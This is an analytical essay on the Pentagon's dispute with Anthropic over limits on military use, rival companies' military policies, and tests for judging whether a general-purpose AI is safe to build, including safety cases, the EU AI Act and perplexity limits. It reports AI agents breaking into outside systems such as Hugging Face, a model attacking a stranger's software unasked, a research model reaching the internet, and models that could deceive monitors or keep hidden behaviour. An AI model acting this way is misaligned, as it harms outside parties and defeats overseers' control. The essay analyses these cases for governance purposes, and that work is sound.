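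For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant the pending request to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

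### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits, but a commander facing a missile attack might not have time to call.

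The D.C. Circuit's majority took this worry seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's view that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

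Amodei accepted that the government, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He said that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail. Similarly, an engineer can say that a bridge won't bear a tank without overruling the general who wants to cross it. The comparison suits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because Anthropic mainly feared that AI surveillance would be effective.

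Democratic authority is a good reason to let the government choose its own equipment, but a weaker reason to penalise a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked. The Pentagon answered that ending its own purchases would still leave Claude inside products that contractors supplied. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and found no sign that officials had considered those rules.

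The government's account of the danger also changed. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot reach a copy once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Such tests may not be enough, since researchers have built models with hidden behaviour that survived safety training. But any supplier could hide something in a model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI of the same kind, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

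Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Unpredictability helps the government's case because it makes a supplier's assurances harder to trust, but it also helps Anthropic's because it is a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project in July supported Anthropic's claim that such models aren't ready to act alone with weapons, though it is unlikely to have reassured potential customers.

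### What the other companies did

While Anthropic was defending its two limits, its main American competitors had been loosening theirs.

| Company | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | It removed those words in January 2024 but still banned using its models to develop weapons |
| Meta | Its licence for the open-weight Llama models banned military use | In November 2024 it made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors |
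| Google | Its 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that broke international norms | It dropped both pledges in February 2025 |

Google had adopted its principles after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let that contract lapse, and Palantir and other companies continued the project. The pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. When Google withdrew it, two of its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Rivalry had changed the company's policy, although its technology could have served the same military uses all along.

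Meta's licence had a different weakness, because the company could do little to enforce it against people who already had the weights and were beyond the reach of American courts. Shortly before Meta made its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which the licence forbade. The ban probably restrained the US armed forces more than China's, since American agencies and contractors had reason to respect its terms.

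OpenAI moved from permitting some military work to seeking it. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on defending against drones. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. By the time Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had other suppliers.

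OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and bars the model from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

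The two companies' limits on weapons differ, however. Anthropic's limit would have still applied if the Pentagon had changed its policy, while OpenAI's, as OpenAI described it, refers to that policy. The Pentagon could accept OpenAI's wording without giving a supplier any say over what the military may do in future.

The Pentagon may have lost little from Anthropic's refusal beyond the use of the company's models and the time needed to replace them. Lin also mentions a business partner that switched from Claude to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But not everyone at the competing companies sided with their employer. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing how AI could be misused.

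### Contract, training and law

Anthropic's contract seems to have held for as long as the Pentagon did not object to it. For two years the Pentagon accepted both limits, praised Claude and raised no security concern. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke the terms, but Anthropic could not have known if it had. Anthropic also cannot withdraw a copy already in use, though it can sue or refuse to supply the next model. The United States was in a similar position after it delivered F-14s to the Shah. The threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a government may try to override a supplier's terms, much as it could take a designer's patent in wartime.

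A limit trained into a model stays with each copy, so it doesn't depend on anyone watching the user. Anthropic writes down the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution, and trains the model to follow them. This builds the maker's purpose into the product about as directly as anyone has managed. Pitt saw only bricks and pavement in Moses's bridges, but an observer can read Claude's constitution and test whether the model follows it.

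The D.C. Circuit treated that as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it. A model that refuses on principle may look the same to a commander as one that breaks down. Training is also an uncertain way to enforce a ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons. An agency could ask a model to match one name with one address, then repeat the request for millions of people, and no single request would look like mass surveillance. The buyer also tests each model and can reject one that refuses too much, so a developer that wants the contract has a reason to train a model that refuses less.

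Legal limits apply whichever company wins the contract. But under an "all lawful uses" clause they may be the only limits left, and few of them cover autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress could set firmer limits on weapons or surveillance. The argument from democratic authority would then support those limits, and a supplier would no longer have to impose them alone. Someone would still have to check how the armed forces used the models, which secrecy makes difficult.

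The law also affects what happens to a developer that refuses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products. If many stop, the exclusion will cost Anthropic more than its sales to the Pentagon, even though Lin struck down the order that would have forced contractors to choose.

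Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It could refuse to drop its limits because most of its customers were outside defence. A company that sold mainly to the armed forces would have had to drop its limits or risk going out of business.

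## How should one judge whether a general-purpose AI system is safe to build?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons because the model wasn't yet reliable enough. It refused to allow mass surveillance mainly because existing law didn't address what AI makes possible. Neither refusal depended much on what Anthropic had built Claude for. Anyone deciding whether to build a general-purpose system can likewise judge it by its capabilities and by the circumstances, including the law, in which people will build and release it, as well as by its intended purpose, though each test misses some dangers.

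### Testing without a fixed task

The purpose test works best for AI with only one task. Relins and Birks (2026) explain why in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using examples from policing. The developers of a program that predicts reoffending have to define its task before they can train it. They can then count its mistakes, compare its error rates for different ethnic groups and list the uses they have checked. They have to do much of this work anyway to make the program function.

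A police force that adopts a general-purpose model can skip that work. An officer can ask the same model to draft an email, summarise a witness statement or assess a report about a child at risk, and each new use takes only as long as writing the request. There is no agreed standard for what makes a summary of a witness statement correct. It could leave out the one fact that mattered even if every sentence in it were true. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of these models until there is adequate evidence about their safety.

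A force could recover some of the lost assurance by choosing a task itself, for example by letting officers use the model only to transcribe interviews and counting the errors. But this testing depends on a purpose chosen by the user, and a developer has to decide whether to train a model before any user has chosen one.

### What the model can do

Developers rely mostly on capability tests, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules based on them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools and access,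 it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A threshold for requiring safeguards can be set too high. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had not yet rated any model "Critical", so its rule requiring safeguards during development did not cover the models involved. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded in August by tightening its controls and starting to rewrite its safety framework.

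Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. Failing a hard test helps show the limits of a model's ability, but passing shows only a minimum. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that the leading companies justify releases partly by such upper limits. OpenAI's Astra models have now beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so it can no longer show what they are unable to do. Tests of ability alone also cannot predict whether a model will attack someone unasked, as Mythos 5 did.

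### Three tests in one law

The EU's AI Act uses all three tests. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the conditions of use. Officials look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so they don't have to guess at motives. For example, software for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act, while similar software for ranking holiday photographs does not.

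This approach would not work for a model built for no particular use, so the Act classifies general-purpose models by capability. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer sells it. The Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and regulators presume a model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

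The EU's AI Act also considers how a system is used, but it doesn't always regulate more dangerous uses more strictly. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It therefore covers a company's public chatbot but not a version that an army uses only to choose targets. EU governments wanted to keep control of national security, so the exclusion has little to do with how much harm these systems might do.

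Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it became controversial in autumn 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that got into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

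The text of the Act supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-in at Hugging Face had real-world effects. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the laboratory. OpenAI also never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The Commission probably has a better case when the developer later sells the model, because under its guidelines the developer must manage the risks during development too.

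OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the EU category and covers models it has released and some internal uses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December, and that formal investigations could begin that month. If the companies' lawyers win, the law will barely apply to the period in which these incidents happened.

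### Can anyone judge safety from the model alone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that testing an AI model's capabilities is the wrong way to judge its safety. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. One of its examples is a persuasive email. A marketing department and a fraudster may ask a model for exactly the same text. The list of recipients and the link that the fraudster adds later make one of the emails a crime, but the model has access to neither. A developer who tries to block the fraud will also block honest customers, or the fraudster will get round the restriction by asking for something that looks harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defences outside the model, for example in email filters.

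The results of *CyberDualEval* fit this argument, since the models that refused every unsafe hacking request also refused many safe ones.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that some abilities are too dangerous to make available at all. Its main example is help with designing and making pathogens. Such help is dangerous even if the model never acts on its own, because it reduces the skill a human attacker needs. The reply also argues that a low probability is no reason to ignore a risk if the harm would be large enough.

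The number of users strengthens this objection. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and one in 50 million would start an epidemic if they could. About ten of its users would then be such people, in peacetime as well as in war. In any realistic circumstances, a model with that many users almost certainly has some who want to misuse it, which is the first step towards deliberate misuse.

The ten would-be attackers still need materials and a laboratory, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check the attackers' orders. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model's danger depends partly on such defences. But defenders can update an email filter in hours and accept that some fraud will get through, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and a single epidemic could kill millions. So it seems reasonable to judge the two abilities differently, even when the same model has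 both. A developer can leave the email problem largely to others, but should withhold help with pathogens unless there is good evidence that the other defences would work.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a *safety case* to combine evidence about a machine with evidence about its surroundings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. A safety case might claim that a model in training cannot damage outside systems. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that the model has no route to the internet and that staff would notice if it found one, and give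 evidence for each.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, applies similar thinking to the whole development of a model. The same model gets different safeguards at each of three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for ordinary work | Training it to behave as intended, automatic blocking, monitoring |
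| Release | The public and other organisations use it | Training it to behave as intended, automatic blocking, investigation of misuse |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A Japanese article about the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think training alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using the model, it gains access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, although the model itself may be unchanged.

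OpenAI hopes that one safeguard will work if another fails. Suppose that isolation and monitoring each fail once in 100 escape attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a model clever enough to escape isolation also deceives the monitor half the time, both fail once in 200. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how safeguards fail together, which is hard to get before they do.

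In a September incident, a research model gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now stops such work automatically when monitoring detects a connection, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A familiar reactor design has decades of operating records, while each new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had. OpenAI also writes and approves its own safety cases. A board committee oversees these decisions, but a regulator would have less reason to favor approval.

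### Bills to pay

A company judging whether its own AI system is safe to build can be under great financial pressure to say yes. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported by Fortune. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

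A company in this position can't easily wait a year to finish a safety case, because it needs new products to pay for computers it has already agreed to buy. Its revenue is growing fast, which makes the commitments less alarming but gives it another reason not to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race between a few lightly regulated companies for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is more positive about competition, which it says drives progress, gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating.

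Some AI companies have shown restraint despite financial pressure. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disclosed a training delay at his company. But both companies chose when to stop and when to start again.

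### A limit on predicting text

In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure the pace. Developers would agree on limits and pass each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea and added that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

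Pachocki proposes using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower perplexity means better prediction. If *p* is the probability the model gives to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next, then its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

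A model's perplexity is harder to dispute than an opinion about its purpose, but it reflects only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

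Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35–75%). If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov describes this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would presumably move more of their effort into the later stages.

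Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning. AISI's researchers suspected that training which favours finishing tasks led to Mythos 5's attack on an outsider, and a model is most likely to pick up such a habit during reinforcement learning. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore push companies towards the kind of training suspected of causing the attack.

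### "If we don't build it, others will"

Companies that call for a slower pace have kept building AI, and they often give the same reason. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. This argument compares the total danger with one's own work to the total danger without it, as Thomas Douglas recommends. It can be correct, but only under several conditions.

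The risk that somebody else will build a technology is a reason to build it only if they are really about to do so. The scientists who started work on the atomic bomb believed that Germany would get one, but Germany gave up. The Soviet Union did build a bomb, and spies inside the American project made it easier.

The developer must also replace something worse rather than add to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company's agents attack outsiders 100 times a year. A careful company enters the market and takes half the customers, and its agents attack half as often for each customer. The total falls to 75 attacks, 50 by the careless company's agents and 25 by the careful company's. But if the careless company responds by cutting its testing, and its agents then attack twice as often as before, the total rises to 125. In this example, the newcomer reduces the danger only if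 its rival's rate of attacks rises by less than 50%. In the race model, too, adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous.

A careful newcomer does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals will stay with the careless company.

A leading company that stops delays the danger only by the length of its lead if its followers would keep to the same schedule without it. For hacking, that lead is roughly half a year if the closest followers are open-weight models. But followers may depend on the leader. They can copy its published methods, and OpenAI watches for customers who train imitations on its models' answers. If followers do depend on the leader, they would slow down too, and the company would be wrong to call itself replaceable.

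Researchers could check whether rivals take longer to match an advance when its inventor keeps the method secret. A regulator could ask companies for their training schedules and see whether these changed when a competitor paused or released a model. A pause of several months would provide better evidence than OpenAI's eleven-day pause, which was too short to show much.

The argument may fail for the companies as a group even where it holds for each one. Each of five companies could truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little, even if the technology exists only because the five of them are working on it. A company that believes the argument should want a binding agreement, since it says it can't stop because of the other companies. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. A company would give better evidence of its sincerity by offering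 to stop if named competitors also stop, and to let inspectors check.

Amodei (2026) also gives a different answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the size of the risks depends on what developers and governments do, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it. This is true of safeguards and testing. It is also a convenient belief for the head of an AI company, because it makes building AI better look like the answer to most objections.

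### One model, two purposes and two contexts

An invented example shows how the tests interact. A company has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws. One sponsor wants to use it to repair hospital networks, and another wants to use it to attack an enemy's. In a calm context, the company gives the model only to vetted customers, and no rival is close behind. In a race, the company rushes to release the model widely during a war. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people.

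Three things can go wrong over a decade:

- The sponsor may attack. The chance is zero if the sponsor wants repairs. If the sponsor wants attacks, it is 0.02 in the calm context and 0.3 in the race.
- Somebody else may misuse the model. The chance that somebody wants to is 0.2 in the calm context and 0.8 in the race, and the chance that they get the model is 0.1 or 0.5. It then works for them with a chance of 0.1 if the company has trained it to refuse attacks, as it would for repairs, and 0.3 otherwise.
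- The model may attack an outsider unasked. The chance is 0.01 in the calm context and 0.1 in the race, and such an attack kills 200 people.

The table adds up the expected deaths in that order.

| | Calm context | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose: repair** | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 40 + 20 = 60 |
| **Purpose: attack** | 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 | 300 + 120 + 20 = 440 |

Changing the purpose from repair to attack multiplies the danger by about 7, and changing the context from calm to a race multiplies it by about 15. A model built for attack in the calm context is less dangerous than one built for repair in the race.

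That ranking depends on the numbers. If the sponsor who wants attacks has more than a 5.2% chance of carrying one out in the calm context, instead of 2%, the model built for attack becomes the more dangerous of the two. The two are equal if the company that wants repairs sells only to vetted customers even during the race, which lowers the chance that an attacker gets its model from 50% to 10% and the expected deaths from 60 to 28. The example is also biased toward finding that context matters more, since the context combines a war, a wide release and a hurried schedule, while the purpose is a single choice. Better refusals could also reverse the ranking, but only if they stopped more than four-fifths of the misuse that succeeds in the race. If they stopped all of it, the model built for repair would still cause 20 expected deaths in the race through unrequested attacks, compared with 28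 for the model built for attack in the calm context.

A model's capability can matter more than both its purpose and the context in which it is built. If the model were so weak that each attack killed a hundredth as many people, all four totals would also fall to a hundredth. The worst combination, a model built for attack during a race, would then cause 4.4 expected deaths, about as many as the strong model causes in the best combination. A developer should therefore first find out how much harm a model could do, and then examine the circumstances at each stage from training to release. The intended purpose matters most where it changes who gets the model or which safeguards it has.
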